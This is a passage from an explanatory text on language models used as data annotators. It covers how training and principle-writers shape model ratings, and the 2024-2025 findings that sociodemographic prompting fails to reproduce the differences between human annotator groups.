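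When a language model does the rating, a record of the procedure would let someone else repeat it, at least while the model remains available. The record does not show whose judgements influenced the model's ratings. These may include the judgements of the people who wrote its training text, those who rated its earlier answers and the employees who wrote its rules. If the developer has disclosed nothing about these people, users of the model cannot find out who they were. Asking the same model ten times does not create ten independent annotators, because all ten answers reflect the same training.

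Chalkidis cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that models trained on human feedback tended to reflect the views of liberal, wealthy and well-educated Americans. Models without that training were closer to people with lower incomes and moderate views. The annotators in the 2022 tables were also well educated, but this doesn't prove that they caused the shift, since researchers also chose the annotators and the rules they followed.

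Changing who writes a model's principles can measurably change how it behaves. In a 2024 experiment that Chalkidis describes, Huang and colleagues trained one model on principles gathered from about 1,000 American adults and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on many measures. When a model follows written principles, describing who wrote them may therefore be more useful than describing the model in any way.

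### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Sociodemographic prompting is an attempt to reintroduce identity into ratings by instructing a model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old Black woman. If it worked, a developer could estimate how different groups would rate a comment without hiring anyone.

The results from 2025 are discouraging. When Giorgi and colleagues had models imitate annotators of hate speech, the models showed far fewer differences between groups than the human annotators had. Huaman Sun, Jiaxin Pei and colleagues tested nine models on the POPQUORN ratings of politeness and offensiveness. When given no identity to imitate, most models produced ratings closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black or Asian annotators. Specifying an identity did not reliably bring the models' ratings closer to that group's, and sometimes made them less accurate.

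Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2025 that training on real annotators' labels also did not solve the problem for people outside the training data.

Even a model that predicted every group's average perfectly would be a poor substitute for a varied pool of annotators. In the earlier worked example, where two groups' averages differed by 0.2, real annotators' average ratings would have an overall standard deviation of about 0.32. If a model gave every simulated annotator their group's average, the standard deviation would be only 0.10. The developer would see far less disagreement than in the real pool, and none within groups.
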